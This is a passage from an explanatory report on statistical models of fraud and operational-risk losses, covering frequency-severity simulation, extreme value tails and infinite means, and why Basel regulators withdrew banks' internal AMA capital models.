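| σ | Median loss | Standard deviation of the yearly total | As a share of the expected total |
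|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $12,969 | $18 million | 2% |
| 2 | $5,406 | $44 million | 5% |
| 2.5 | $1,755 | $136 million | 15% |
| 3 | $444 | $538 million | 60% |

The expected total is $893 million in every row, so a small error in σ matters little for the average but a great deal for the range.

The choice of cells also affects the forecast's spread. Investment complaints average about $145,000 and the others about $14,500. If the modeller gives each group its own cell, both with a σ of 2, the standard deviation of the total rises from $44 million to $72 million, or 8% of the expected total. The single distribution understated how often very large losses occur because it drew investment frauds and extortion emails from the same pool.

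Even with σ known, the 2025 total depends partly on chance. The FBI could easily have recorded $893 million if the expected total was $850 million or $940 million. Allowing for chance in both the observed year and the forecast year raises the standard deviation from 4.9% to about 7%.

Changes in the rate cause larger forecast errors. If the rate varied by 20% from year to year, a negative binomial model would give a standard deviation of about 21%, but one year of AI-tagged counts isn't enough to tell whether 20% is right. If AI-tagged losses instead grew by 26% in 2026, as total losses reported to the FBI did in 2025, they would reach about $1.12 billion. That is close to the total that would occur only once in 1,000 years under the Poisson model.

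The problem gets worse as the data grow. With four times as many complaints, the Poisson model's standard deviation would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, although the next year would be no easier to predict. In *Validating Operational Risk Models*, Acharyya, Couper and colleagues (2023) advise reviewers to ask whether loss experience has changed enough to make older losses irrelevant. They also warn that complexity in these models is often spurious because the data are so poor.

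### A published estimate of cyber losses

*Cyber Risk for the Financial Sector* (Bouveret, 2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, used the same method to estimate what cyber attacks cost financial institutions in a year. The loss sizes came from ORX News, which had 341 attacks on financial institutions reported from 2009 to 2017. About a third had a loss amount, and these losses totaled $6.5 billion, with an average of $66 million and a median of $4.7 million. The number of attacks came from Advisen, whose data showed about 990 events a year from 2011 to 2016.

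Bouveret assumed that the number of losses followed a Poisson distribution. For the size of each loss, he used a lognormal distribution up to $119 million and a generalised Pareto distribution above that. He then simulated 10,000 years. The average annual loss was $97 billion, or about 9% of the net income of a sample of 7,947 banks. Annual losses exceeded $147 billion in 5% of the simulated years and $201 billion in 1%. Simulating a million years gave almost the same figures.

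The formula E[S] = λE[X] provides a check on the simulation. Multiplying 990 attacks by the recorded average loss of $66 million gives $65 billion, but the simulation gave $97 billion. The fitted distribution must therefore have had an average loss of about $98 million, roughly 50% more than the recorded average. Bouveret chose the Pareto tail to allow for large losses that hadn't happened yet. With a lognormal distribution for all losses, the average total was $38 billion, and Bouveret reports that this version fitted the historical losses better. The two estimates differ by $59 billion, more than the $50 billion between the main estimate's average and its 1-in-20 VaR.

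One event in the severity data also more than doubles the average loss. Criminals in Brazil stole an estimated $4 billion through fraudulent payment slips, using half a million transactions at more than 30 banks, and Bouveret counts this as a single attack. The event counts don't fit a Poisson distribution well either. Advisen had 1,373 events in 2013, about 12 standard deviations above the mean of a Poisson distribution with an average of 990. Bouveret dealt with this by running a separate severe scenario with twice the 2013 number of attacks, which gave an average total loss of $268 billion.

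The biggest problem is that the model combines two sources. It took loss sizes from ORX News, which had roughly a dozen losses a year with a known amount, and applied them to the 990 events a year in Advisen's much larger collection. It therefore treated every Advisen incident as if it had cost as much as one whose cost became public, though many probably cost little or nothing. Bouveret lists the mixing of datasets among the paper's caveats and calls the results illustrative.

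Later records show far lower losses than Bouveret's $97 billion a year. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, writing for the IMF in April 2024, used Advisen's data and found that financial firms had reported almost $12 billion in direct cyber losses since 2004, including $2.5 billion since 2020, or about $0.6 billion a year. A chance run of low-loss years can't explain the gap, because half of Bouveret's simulated years had totals above $92 billion.

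Under-reporting explains part of the gap. Barbosa and colleagues note that firms worry about their reputation, that reports arrive late and that many countries don't require them. But $97 billion would be right only if more than 99% of losses were missing from the public record. Indirect costs such as lost customers don't explain the gap either, since Bouveret's data also covered only direct losses. The estimate was probably too high by a factor of ten or more, and most of the error came from the inputs. The same simulation with a dozen losses a year would have given about $1 billion.

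### More attacks or costlier attacks

The method is still useful for separating growth in the number of attacks from growth in their cost, which total losses alone don't show. The number of complaints to the FBI rose 17% in 2025 and the average loss about 7%, so most of the 26% growth in losses came from more complaints. nocash.ro's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* (2026) reports that the number of payment fraud cases in Britain rose 11% while their value rose 4%, so the average loss fell by about 6%. A bank with more cases needs more investigators, while one with larger cases may need lower payment limits or more capital.

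Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk*, give similar reasons for modelling frequency and severity separately. A growing bank has more losses, inflation makes each one larger, and a modeller can put each change into the part of the model it affects. An assumed increase from AI can be handled the same way. The 135 AI-tagged complaints about business email compromise had an average loss of about $224,000. With a σ of 2, the expected total is $30 million and the standard deviation is $19 million. Doubling the number of attacks raises the expected total to $61 million and the standard deviation to $27 million. Doubling the size of each loss gives the same expected total but a standard deviation of $38 million.

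Insurance is also easier to handle this way. Acharyya and colleagues recommend modelling losses before recoveries and applying insurance afterwards. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per fraud and every past fraud was smaller. The bank's net losses would all be zero, and a model fitted to them would forecast zero even for a $10 million fraud. If the modeller simulates gross losses and applies the policy to each one, the bank's share of that fraud is $9 million.

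The range is too narrow, but it is still useful as a minimum for how much totals vary by chance. Suppose the FBI reports $50 million in AI-tagged business email compromise losses for 2026, up from $30 million. With so few complaints and a standard deviation of $19 million, that two-thirds rise could easily happen without any change in what criminals do.

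## How are the largest losses estimated, and how reliable are the estimates?

Modellers estimate the largest losses with extreme value theory, which fits a separate distribution to the few losses above a high threshold. A lognormal curve fitted to the whole record is less suitable for predicting losses larger than any in the record, because thousands of small losses determine its shape. Extreme value theory gives reasonable estimates for losses about as large as those already seen. For a loss expected once in 1,000 years, an estimate from a typical bank's data can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even when every assumption holds.

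### Fitting the tail on its own

The modeller chooses a threshold u, say $1 million, and works out how far each larger loss exceeds it. A loss of $3.5 million has an excess of $2.5 million. The modeller then fits the generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has two parameters: a scale β, measured in dollars, and the tail index ξ. For a loss X that is above the threshold, the probability that the excess is more than y is:

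P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

If the threshold u and the scale β are both $1 million and the shape ξ is 1, half of the losses above $1 million also exceed $2 million, a tenth exceed $10 million, and a hundredth exceed $100 million. If ξ is 0.5, only about one in 2,550 exceeds $100 million.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, justifies this choice of distribution. For nearly every loss distribution in common use, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The modeller therefore needs to know only β and ξ, not the full distribution. But the losses have to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there have to be many of them, since only a few will exceed the threshold.

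The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes the choice as a trade-off, because a high threshold can leave too little data above it and a low one can give a poor fit to the theoretical distribution. Modellers often repeat the fit at many thresholds and look for a range in which ξ stays about the same. Others take the lowest threshold at which a statistical test doesn't reject the generalised Pareto distribution, or leave the choice to an algorithm. These methods often give different thresholds, and the estimate of ξ changes with the threshold.

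### The loss exceeded once in 1,000 years

Suppose that λ losses a year exceed the threshold. The number per year that exceed some higher level x is λ multiplied by the probability above, with y = x − u. Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for x gives the single loss that the bank should exceed once in T years:

x = u + (β/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

"Once in 1,000 years" here means a chance of about one in 1,000 next year. It doesn't assume that the bank, or the criminals who target it, will stay the same for 1,000 years. Because a single loss dominates an extreme year, x also roughly approximates the VaR of the yearly total.

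For a bank with u = β = $1 million and ten losses a year above the threshold, λT is 10,000 when T = 1,000. If ξ is 0.9, then 10,000^0.9 is about 3,981, and the formula gives $1 million + ($1 million / 0.9) × 3,980, or about $4.4 billion. If ξ is 1.1, it gives about $22.8 billion.

| ξ | Loss exceeded once in 10 years | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | Expected yearly total of losses above $1 million |
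|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $26 million | $418 million | $35 million |
| 0.9 | $70 million | $4.4 billion | $110 million |
| 1.0 | $100 million | $10 billion | Infinite |
| 1.1 | $144 million | $22.8 billion | Infinite |
| 1.4 | $451 million | $284 billion | Infinite |

The bank's own data are too limited to show which row of the table is right. When modellers estimate ξ by maximum likelihood, the usual method, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 losses, which take this bank ten years to collect, and ξ near 1, the standard error is 0.2. An estimate of 1.0 then has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4, which includes every value of ξ in the table. Narrowing the interval to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take about 1,600 losses, or 160 years of records. Eighty similar banks could collect that many in two years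 by pooling their data, but the pooled estimate would be reliable only if their losses all follow the same distribution.

The estimates are less certain for rarer losses. Raising the shape parameter ξ from 0.9 to 1.1 doubles the estimated once-in-ten-years loss but increases the once-in-1,000-years estimate fivefold. The bank has ten years of loss data, so the once-in-ten-years estimate stays close to what it has observed.

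Another common method, the Hill estimator, divides each loss by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm and averages the results. Losses of two, three and ten times the threshold have logarithms of 0.69, 1.10 and 2.30, so the estimate of ξ is 1.36. The standard error is ξ/√n, or 0.1 for this bank. This error is smaller because the method assumes that the tail follows an exact power law from the threshold upwards, which may not be true.

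A single event can greatly change the estimate of the largest losses. If the bank's Hill estimate is 1.00 from 100 losses, adding one loss the size of the October 2026 Binance theft, about $6.3 billion, raises it to 1.08. The estimated once-in-1,000-years loss then rises from $10 billion to about $19 billion, so a bank that set its capital at that level would have to nearly double it.

### When the average loss is infinite

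An infinite mean is a property of the fitted distribution, since no bank can lose an infinite amount of money. It implies that the average of past losses never settles down and tends to rise as the record gets longer. In the example with ξ = 1.1, the loss exceeded once in 100 years is about $1.8 billion, more than 12 times the once-in-ten-years loss. Because losses that large are only a tenth as frequent, rarer losses cost more per year than common ones. A budget based on the average of the last ten years would usually be too low, sometimes ruinously so.

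An infinite mean also undermines the usual argument for pooling risks. If two identical banks with 10 losses a year above the threshold merge, the merged bank's once-in-1,000-years loss is 1.87 times that of each original bank when ξ = 0.9 and 2.14 times when ξ = 1.1. The merger therefore reduces the total capital needed when ξ = 0.9 but increases it when ξ = 1.1.

Published estimates often fall in this range. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), Moscadelli (2004) analysed operational losses collected by the Basel Committee and found an infinite mean in six of eight business lines, though the evidence was statistically significant in only two. His estimates correspond to ξ between about 0.8 and 1.4. The same review reports estimates for cyber losses that correspond to ξ between about 1.4 and 1.7. (Many papers give α, which is 1/ξ, so a lower α means a heavier tail.)

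The mean forecast loss can be infinite even when the estimate of ξ is below 1. A careful modeller would average the forecast over all the values of ξ that the data allow, and *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) notes that the mean is then infinite if there is any probability that the true tail has an infinite mean (ξ of 1 or more). The modeller can rule out such values in advance, but the forecast is then finite because of that decision rather than the data.

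Capping the size of a loss is more practical. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be certain that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution, and that modellers can cut the distribution off or attach a lighter tail far out. Reinsurers similarly limit their cover by contract. If the bank in the example can't lose more than $1 billion in one event, the expected yearly total is about $63 million with ξ = 0.9 and $99 million with ξ = 1.1. With a cap of $100 billion, the totals are $82 million and $197 million.

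The cap makes the expected total far less sensitive to ξ, so a bank can make a usable budget forecast even if it doesn't know whether the uncapped mean is infinite. It needs a good reason for the cap, such as its total assets or the most that its systems will let anyone transfer in a day. Without a cap, the variance is infinite whenever ξ is 0.5 or more, so the formula for the standard deviation of the yearly total gives no answer.

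### A French record of cyber complaints

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses 208,037 cybercrime complaints made to the French Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban areas, from July 2015 to April 2019. This is a much larger sample than any one bank has. Of these complaints, 60,985 included a loss above zero. The median loss was €522, the average €3,477 and the largest about €8.1 million.

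The 1,100 largest amounts were checked by hand against the written complaints. The most common error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. Such errors hardly affect the median, but they move ordinary losses into the tail.

The method fits the whole distribution at once, with a lognormal curve for ordinary losses, a generalised Pareto tail and an exponential curve as a bridge between them. Because the pieces must join smoothly, only four parameters need to be estimated. An algorithm starts with guesses for the lognormal parameters and the threshold where the tail begins, estimates the tail's shape parameter ξ, holds it fixed while re-estimating the others, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The modeller doesn't have to choose a threshold, and if the data can be fitted without the bridge, it shrinks to nothing, as it did here.

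The algorithm put the threshold at €9,999, with 3.4% of losses above it, and estimated ξ at 0.81. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and the estimates ranged from about 0.79 to 0.82. They concluded that the mean loss is finite, which an insurer needs to set a premium.

The algorithm's range is too narrow because leaving out a tenth of the data shows how stable one method is, but not whether another method would agree with it. At the same threshold, the Hill estimator gave 0.96 and maximum likelihood gave 0.98. The maximum likelihood range, 0.93 to 1.04, doesn't overlap with the algorithm's and includes values that imply an infinite mean. The range printed for the Hill estimate, 0.55 to 1.37, seems to be ten times too wide for about 2,000 losses.

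Dacorogna and colleagues also tried existing methods that choose their own thresholds. Ordering the results by threshold shows a pattern:

| Share of losses below the threshold | Method | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 96.6% | Researchers' algorithm | 0.81 |
| 96.6% | Maximum likelihood | 0.98 |
| 97.4% | Danielsson and others | 0.87 |
| 99.45% | Hall, special case | 0.73 |
| 99.6% | Reiss and Thomas | 0.68 |
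| 99.77% | Hall | 0.62 |

Existing methods that set higher thresholds give lighter tails. This trend supports a finite mean better than the algorithm's narrow range does, although only about 140 losses are above the highest threshold. A finite mean is also plausible because most complaints came from individuals, who can't lose much more than they own. The losses of companies and banks have no such limit, so the result may not apply to them.

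The threshold of €9,999 is suspicious because it falls just below a round number, as do the thresholds for fraud (€8,999) and breach of trust (€14,999). The researchers note that victims tend to report round numbers, so the algorithm may have found where those reports cluster rather than where the tail begins.

The fitted model also underestimated losses that were well within the data. One loss in 200 exceeded about €87,000, or 25 times the average, but the model put this level at 13 times the average. About 300 complaints exceeded the true level, so a lack of data can't explain the error. The model did better on the largest 0.23% of losses. These averaged 114 times the overall mean, and the model gave 104 or 132 times, depending on the formula. Two methods with thresholds near 97.4% gave at least 227 times.

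### What the Advisen losses show

Advisen's collection of public reports contains larger losses, mostly from US organisations. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, of which 4,667 had a loss amount above zero. About 85% of these losses were under $2 million, but 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17%, or about eight events, exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5%, about 23 losses, added up to roughly as much as all the others.

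*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping team, drew a stronger conclusion from the same collection, that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. It used the 3,792 losses for which the company's revenue and number of employees were also known. The Hill estimates mostly implied ξ above 2, for nearly every type of event and every business sector.

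A value that high is hard to believe. With ξ = 2, the bank in the earlier example would have a once-in-1,000-years loss of $50 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly economic output. The estimate is probably so high because Malavasi and colleagues calculated the Hill estimator at many thresholds, including low ones that let in ordinary losses, and summarised the results together. For phishing and similar scams, the smallest loss was $800 and the median was $550,000, so half of the losses were at least about 690 times the smallest. With the threshold at the smallest loss, the Hill estimate would be more than 3 whatever the sizes of the largest losses.

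The same problem affects their generalised Pareto fits. They used the lowest threshold at which a test didn't reject the distribution, which for eight of the 14 event types meant no threshold. The fit for unauthorised data collection, for example, used all 113 losses, including one of $50. But a test on so few losses will often fail to reject a wrong distribution, and the theorem doesn't cover losses as small as $50.

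The data used by Shevchenko and colleagues are also consistent with a finite mean. They fitted a lognormal curve with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, which implies a σ of about 3.2. This curve puts 1.6% of losses above $100 million and 0.20% above $1 billion, close to the 1.4% and 0.17% observed. Between those two levels, the curve falls at nearly the same rate as a Pareto tail with ξ of about 1.1, which has an infinite mean.

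The two curves give very different forecasts beyond the data. Starting from the 0.17% of losses above $1 billion, a Pareto tail with ξ = 1.1 implies that one loss in 100,000 exceeds about $284 billion. The lognormal curve puts the same one-in-100,000 loss at about $80 billion. Eight losses above $1 billion are too few to show which curve is right. Even the average depends on the curve, since the recorded losses average about $10.8 million, a third less than the fitted mean.

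Heavy tails also make it hard to compare types of attack. Malavasi and colleagues tested whether a separate model for each event type fitted better than one joint model, but the test was inconclusive, which they attributed to the extreme losses. Testing whether AI-enabled frauds have a heavier tail than other frauds is difficult for the same reason, and there are far fewer large losses to compare and much less reliable labels.

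### Two capital figures from the same bank data

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) study, shows how much the estimation method matters even with a very large sample. It estimates the 1-in-1,000 VaR for 74 large banks together in two ways, using more than 700,000 losses of at least €20,000 that the banks reported to ORX between 2002 and 2017.

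The analytical method adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average yearly loss, using the formula for a Poisson number of losses. Another method, the loss distribution approach, models loss counts as Poisson and severities as generalised Pareto, and assumes that losses in different cells are independent.

| | Expected yearly loss | 1-in-1,000 VaR | VaR as a share of 2017 gross income |
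|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical method | €23.8 billion | €56.7 billion | 5.7% |
| Loss distribution approach | €44.8 billion | €117.5 billion | 11.8% |

The range of 6% to 12% comes from only two methods, and neither figure includes the uncertainty in its own parameters, so the range shouldn't be read as a confidence interval. The loss distribution approach also departs from extreme value theory. It fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the average loss in each period, starting from zero, but the theory applies to individual losses above a high threshold.

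The expected losses can be checked against losses in ordinary years, but the two VaR figures cannot. ORX's later reports give an average of €23.8 billion a year for 2019 to 2023 and €13.8 billion for 2024. The analytical method's expected loss, which is the average of past losses, matched the 2019 to 2023 figure almost exactly, while the loss distribution approach's was nearly twice as high. The close match is partly luck, because ORX's membership has changed since then and the sample included the large fines that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Still, the more complex loss distribution approach clearly did worse on the expected total.

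For cyber losses the methods disagree much more. The analytical VaR was between 0.25% and 0.65% of gross income, depending on which event types Aldasoro and colleagues counted as cyber. The loss distribution approach gave estimates of up to about 4.2%, more than six times the top of that range. The figures also include losses that criminals didn't cause. The narrow definition combines deliberate damage to computer systems with all technology failures, which account for most of the losses. The wide definition adds all theft and fraud by outsiders, so it would include deepfake frauds, but also forged cheques and robberies.

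### When attackers change their methods

The best argument for extreme value theory is that it makes the assumption about the tail visible. Fitting one lognormal curve to all of a bank's losses also involves an assumption about once-in-1,000-years losses, but it is hidden in σ, which is determined by thousands of small losses. If a bank publishes its threshold, ξ and the number of losses above the threshold, others can calculate the standard error and check whether a different threshold would change the estimate. The French study's tables, for example, give readers enough information to doubt its range for ξ.

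That argument is sound for describing past losses, but forecasting also depends on the tail staying the same, and the evidence for that is weak. Malavasi and colleagues let the parameters change over time and found that phishing and extortion became more frequent between 2008 and 2020, while the fitted scale of the losses rose and their tail became lighter. Shevchenko and colleagues take the rise in phishing and extortion as evidence that criminals adapt, and conclude that companies need to supplement past losses with scenario analysis, which is structured expert judgement about what could happen.

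Dacorogna and colleagues found no clear trend in the number or size of large losses, which is the best evidence that the tail is stable. But their two statistical tests on the monthly number of large losses disagreed, and 46 months is a short period for such tests. The data also end in April 2019, before deepfake calls and chatbots were cheap and widely available, so the tail could have changed a lot since then.

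Flood engineers have to account for a changing climate, but criminals, unlike rivers, look for weaknesses in defences and choose how much to steal. If a bank stops staff from approving transfers above €1 million on the basis of a video call, it prevents some of the largest losses. Criminals may respond by splitting the theft into smaller transfers or by attacking the approval system itself. The size of the largest loss then depends on how the bank and the criminals have most recently adapted, so a ξ estimated from the previous ten years can be too high or too low.

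The losses are also probably not independent. If one group uses the same cloned voice against 30 companies in a month, the 30 losses contain much less information than losses from 30 separate frauds. The usual standard error formula assumes independence, so it would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

These objections apply most strongly to the once-in-1,000-years figure, which was already unreliable. The method is still worth using for loss levels near the edge of the data. The bank in the example could report a once-in-ten-years loss of about $100 million, with a range of $26 million to $451 million from uncertainty about ξ alone, and update the estimate every year. If two or three losses exceed the top of that range within a few years, the bank has good reason to think the old distribution no longer applies, whether or not AI is the cause.

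## Why did bank regulators stop relying on these models?

Regulators stopped using banks' own operational risk models to set capital because the results varied too much from year to year and from bank to bank. The rules had required banks to estimate the 1-in-1,000 VaR, the figure that loss data support least. The US Federal Reserve still simulates the frequency and severity of losses in its yearly stress tests, but it estimates a much less extreme loss and doesn't fit a curve to the tail.

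### How the models entered the rules

After a rogue trader brought down Barings, a British bank, in 1995, supervisors began to treat operational risk as a subject of its own. *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* (Sands, Liao and Ma, 2016) traces the rules from that point. In a 1998 Basel Committee survey, few banks had made much progress in measuring operational risk. In 2004, Basel II required banks to hold capital for it. A bank could hold 15% of its average gross income, hold 12% to 18% depending on the line of business, or, if its supervisor agreed, use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA).

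An AMA model had to calculate the 1-in-1,000 VaR from four inputs: the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios written by experts, and an assessment of the bank's business environment and controls. The Basel Committee left most of the method to banks and national supervisors. Most of the largest US banks adopted the AMA, but of the four largest British banks only Barclays did. Some critics thought the Committee had introduced the charge mainly to offset a fall in capital for bad loans under Basel II, which would mean that the size of the charge mattered more than its accuracy.

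Sands and colleagues estimate that by 2015 the world's 30 most systemically important banks held about $411 billion of equity against operational risk.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing the AMA. It called the modelling "unduly complex" and said it had left some banks with too little capital. It also blamed the AMA for excessive variation in risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that regulators divide a bank's capital by to get its capital ratio. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the wide range of modelling practices had "eroded confidence" in those ratios. The Committee published its final standards in December 2017 and the market risk part in January 2019, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Basel III, GSIB Surcharge and Revised Standardized Approach Proposals* (2026).

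### One set of losses, three capital figures

Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, show the instability with real losses from one cell of an unnamed US bank's model. They looked for the two parameters of a lognormal distribution that best fitted the losses. Normally one pair stands out, but here many pairs fitted almost equally well, because a smaller typical loss with a wider spread can produce much the same record as a larger typical loss with a narrower spread. The pairs implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion, and a few new losses could move the best fit from one to another.

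Ames and Schuermann worked at Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm with bank clients, and Scott advised State Street, a bank with an unusually high operational risk charge, so they had reasons to want a gentler rule. But the Federal Reserve, which has no such interest, reached the same conclusion using the loss records of all the large US banks. Its *Operational Risk Model* (2025) describes tests of lognormal and Pareto distributions for the largest losses. The Fed rejected this approach for its stress tests because the fitted parameters changed too much when new large losses were added.

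Statisticians often stabilise such a model by giving outliers less weight. In operational risk, the outliers contain most of the information about extreme losses, so giving them less weight discards much of what the modeller wants to know.

The target made the problem worse because many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of losses from which to estimate a once-in-1,000-years total. Ames and colleagues suggested that banks instead estimate the 95th percentile, a once-in-20-years total, and that regulators multiply it by a fixed number. For the bank in the previous section, raising ξ from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the once-in-20-years loss by about 2.4, from $131 million to $309 million, compared with five for the once-in-1,000-years loss. The regulators' multiplier would then clearly be a policy choice rather than a measurement.

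Modellers also had many choices to make. In *Even for me, AMA models are too complicated*, Ruben Cohen, who spent ten years in operational risk analytics at Citi, counts the adjustable numbers in a small AMA model. A model with 15 cells has at least two severity parameters per cell, which makes 30, and a correlation for each of the 105 pairs of cells, for a total of at least 135. A model with 40 cells would have 780 correlations alone. Ten years of yearly totals for 15 cells provide only 150 numbers, and Cohen says the correlations in such data are almost entirely noise. Banks replaced these correlations with figures influenced by their talks with regulators.

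Cohen's count probably overstates the problem, since the adjustable numbers don't matter equally. The capital figure depends mostly on one very large loss, so the shape of a few severity distributions has far more effect than most of the 105 correlations. An example from Ames and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Several banks paid penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and a modeller could classify the penalties as internal fraud or as improper business practice. The same loss might leave capital unchanged in one category and raise it enormously in the other.

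Regulators could see from published figures that the models' results varied widely. Among 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks, operational risk grew from 9% to 13% of risk-weighted assets between 2008 and 2012. Among eight US banks in 2014, the median share was 24%, with a range of 16% to 32%. Ames and colleagues think it more likely that US supervisors approved more conservative models than that US banks ran twice the risk, although lawsuits do cost banks more in the United States. In 2016, Bank of America reported operational risk-weighted assets of exactly $500 billion, according to Sands and colleagues. A simulation is unlikely to produce such a round number, so the figure probably came from some agreement with supervisors.

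### Paying for other banks' losses

Few banks have had enough large losses of their own to fit the tail of a loss distribution, so the rules required them to use other banks' losses too. Most used ORX's anonymous pooled data, which describe each loss only by region, business line and event type.

Ames and colleagues say that pooled loss data can enrich one bank's model but be an "infection" in another's. The LIBOR penalties could drive the capital requirement of a bank that had never taken part in setting LIBOR, because the bank could not identify those losses in the pool and argue for their removal. Some banks tried to exclude losses on statistical grounds, but regulators seldom agreed.

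The capital figure also tended only to rise. Banks across the industry usually fix the weakness behind a large loss, but the loss stays in the data and raises everyone's estimate. Scenarios and better controls could in principle have offset this, but US banks believed their regulators would accept these inputs only when they increased capital. Basel II also let banks use insurance to reduce the charge by up to 20%, but as far as Ames and colleagues knew, no US bank had ever obtained any reduction this way.

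### Losses that the past did not foreshadow

Legal losses did the most damage to the models' reputation. Ames and colleagues cite figures showing that US regulators' fines and penalties on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. Sands and colleagues examined 3,250 publicly reported bank losses from ORX News and found that the largest 250 accounted for $468 billion, or 85% of the total.

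| Type of loss | Share of the largest 250, by value |
|---|---|
| Regulatory penalties and compensation | 76% |
| Fraud | 16% |
| Other legal settlements | 4% |
| Rogue traders | 3% |
| Cyber | 1% |

Sands and colleagues conclude that a model fitted to a bank's own history would have "massively underestimated" what most major Western banks lost from 2009 onwards. Mortgage-backed securities, auction-rate securities and British payment protection insurance caused about two-thirds of the regulatory losses. The median time from the start of the misconduct to the public settlement was six years, so in 2008 banks had already caused many of the losses they would later pay for, but their databases didn't contain them.

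Once the settlements arrived, the models could make the opposite error and overestimate future losses. They predicted further losses after a large penalty, even though the bank had often already withdrawn the product that led to it.

Sands and colleagues argue that a bank's own losses predicted penalties less well than its presence in a market where a regulator had already fined a competitor. They accept that past losses do predict frequent, small losses, such as those from card fraud. Peter Sands ran Standard Chartered, a large British bank, until 2015 and still held shares in it, but his paper takes no position on how much capital banks should hold.

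### The replacement formula

The 2016 proposal replaced the models with arithmetic. A bank first calculates its business indicator, a three-year average of income and some expenses, and applies a percentage that rises with size: 11% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €2 billion, 19% of the next €7 billion, and so on up to 29%. The result is the business indicator component (BIC). The bank then calculates a loss component (LC) from ten years of its own losses. This is seven times the average yearly loss, plus seven times the yearly average of losses above €10 million, plus five times the yearly average of losses above €100 million. For a bank with a business indicator above €1 billion, the two combine as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718:

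capital = €110 million + (BIC − €110 million) × ln(e − 1 + LC/BIC)

When LC equals BIC, the logarithm is 1 and capital equals the BIC.

Suppose a bank has a business indicator of €5 billion, so its BIC is €790 million. It loses €40 million a year, all in events below €10 million. Its LC is €280 million and its capital is €606 million. Then it suffers one fraud of €200 million, which adds €20 million to its average annual loss over ten years. That €20 million counts 19 times because the fraud exceeds both thresholds, so the LC rises to €660 million and capital rises 23%, to €748 million. In the previous section, one very large loss nearly doubled the capital of a bank that used a fitted tail.

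Critics, most of them with ties to the banks, found many problems with the formula. ORX (2016) surveyed 54 banks and found that 75% would need more capital, with a median increase of 33%. Capital as a share of income would also vary more between banks than before in every region except Australia, although the reform was meant to improve comparability. The thresholds also caused jumps in the LC. A loss of exactly €100 million adds €140 million to the LC, while a loss one euro larger adds €190 million.

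Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, argue that the formula barely responds to risk. Doubling the loss component raises capital by at most 33%. They compare two banks with the same income and average losses, one with only small losses and the other with only losses above €100 million. The second would hold at most 50% more capital under the formula, whereas under a VaR model, capital for banks of similar size at the two extremes could differ by a factor of more than 30. The formula also protects banks unevenly, since the capital it requires in their examples ranges from enough to cover a once-in-100-years total loss to enough for a once-in-a-million-years total loss.

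These calculations show convincingly that the formula is a crude measure of risk. Mignola and colleagues' claim that internal models give steadier results is less convincing. In their simulations, they drew losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution to them, so the internal model always had the right shape. Real banks don't know the shape, which caused much of the trouble with the AMA. The simulations also gave banks different incomes each time while keeping the pattern of losses the same, which was the main reason the formula's results varied. Mignola and both colleagues worked for banks, Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse.

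The Committee changed the formula before adopting it. In the final standard, the loss component is 15 times the average yearly loss, with no €10 million or €100 million thresholds, and national authorities may exclude past losses entirely.

### Were the regulators at fault?

Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, argues that significant regulatory failures, as well as banks' own failings, contributed to the AMA's withdrawal. Cohen thinks that the Basel Committee set firm rules before anyone understood operational risk well or had enough data, and that supervisors then filled the gaps one at a time. Ames and colleagues blame US supervisors for tying capital so closely to past losses that neither judgement nor better controls could lower it.

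The supervisors' caution was reasonable, because a bank that writes its own scenarios and benefits from low figures has a motive to write mild ones. But that caution left the models with little data except past losses, which weren't enough to support the estimate the rules required. The AMA's record is therefore strong evidence against having interested parties use the method to estimate an extreme percentile. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of ordinary yearly totals, which the AMA didn't have to get right.

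Many banks kept their models. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would redeploy them for Pillar 2, the part of the Basel rules under which supervisors review each bank's risks and can ask for capital above the standard minimum. Hinchliffe thought modelling there could become more sophisticated if the Committee recalibrated the formula and supervisors used Pillar 2 properly. Under Pillar 2, a supervisor can question a model's assumptions without accepting its output as the capital requirement.

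### What US supervisors use now

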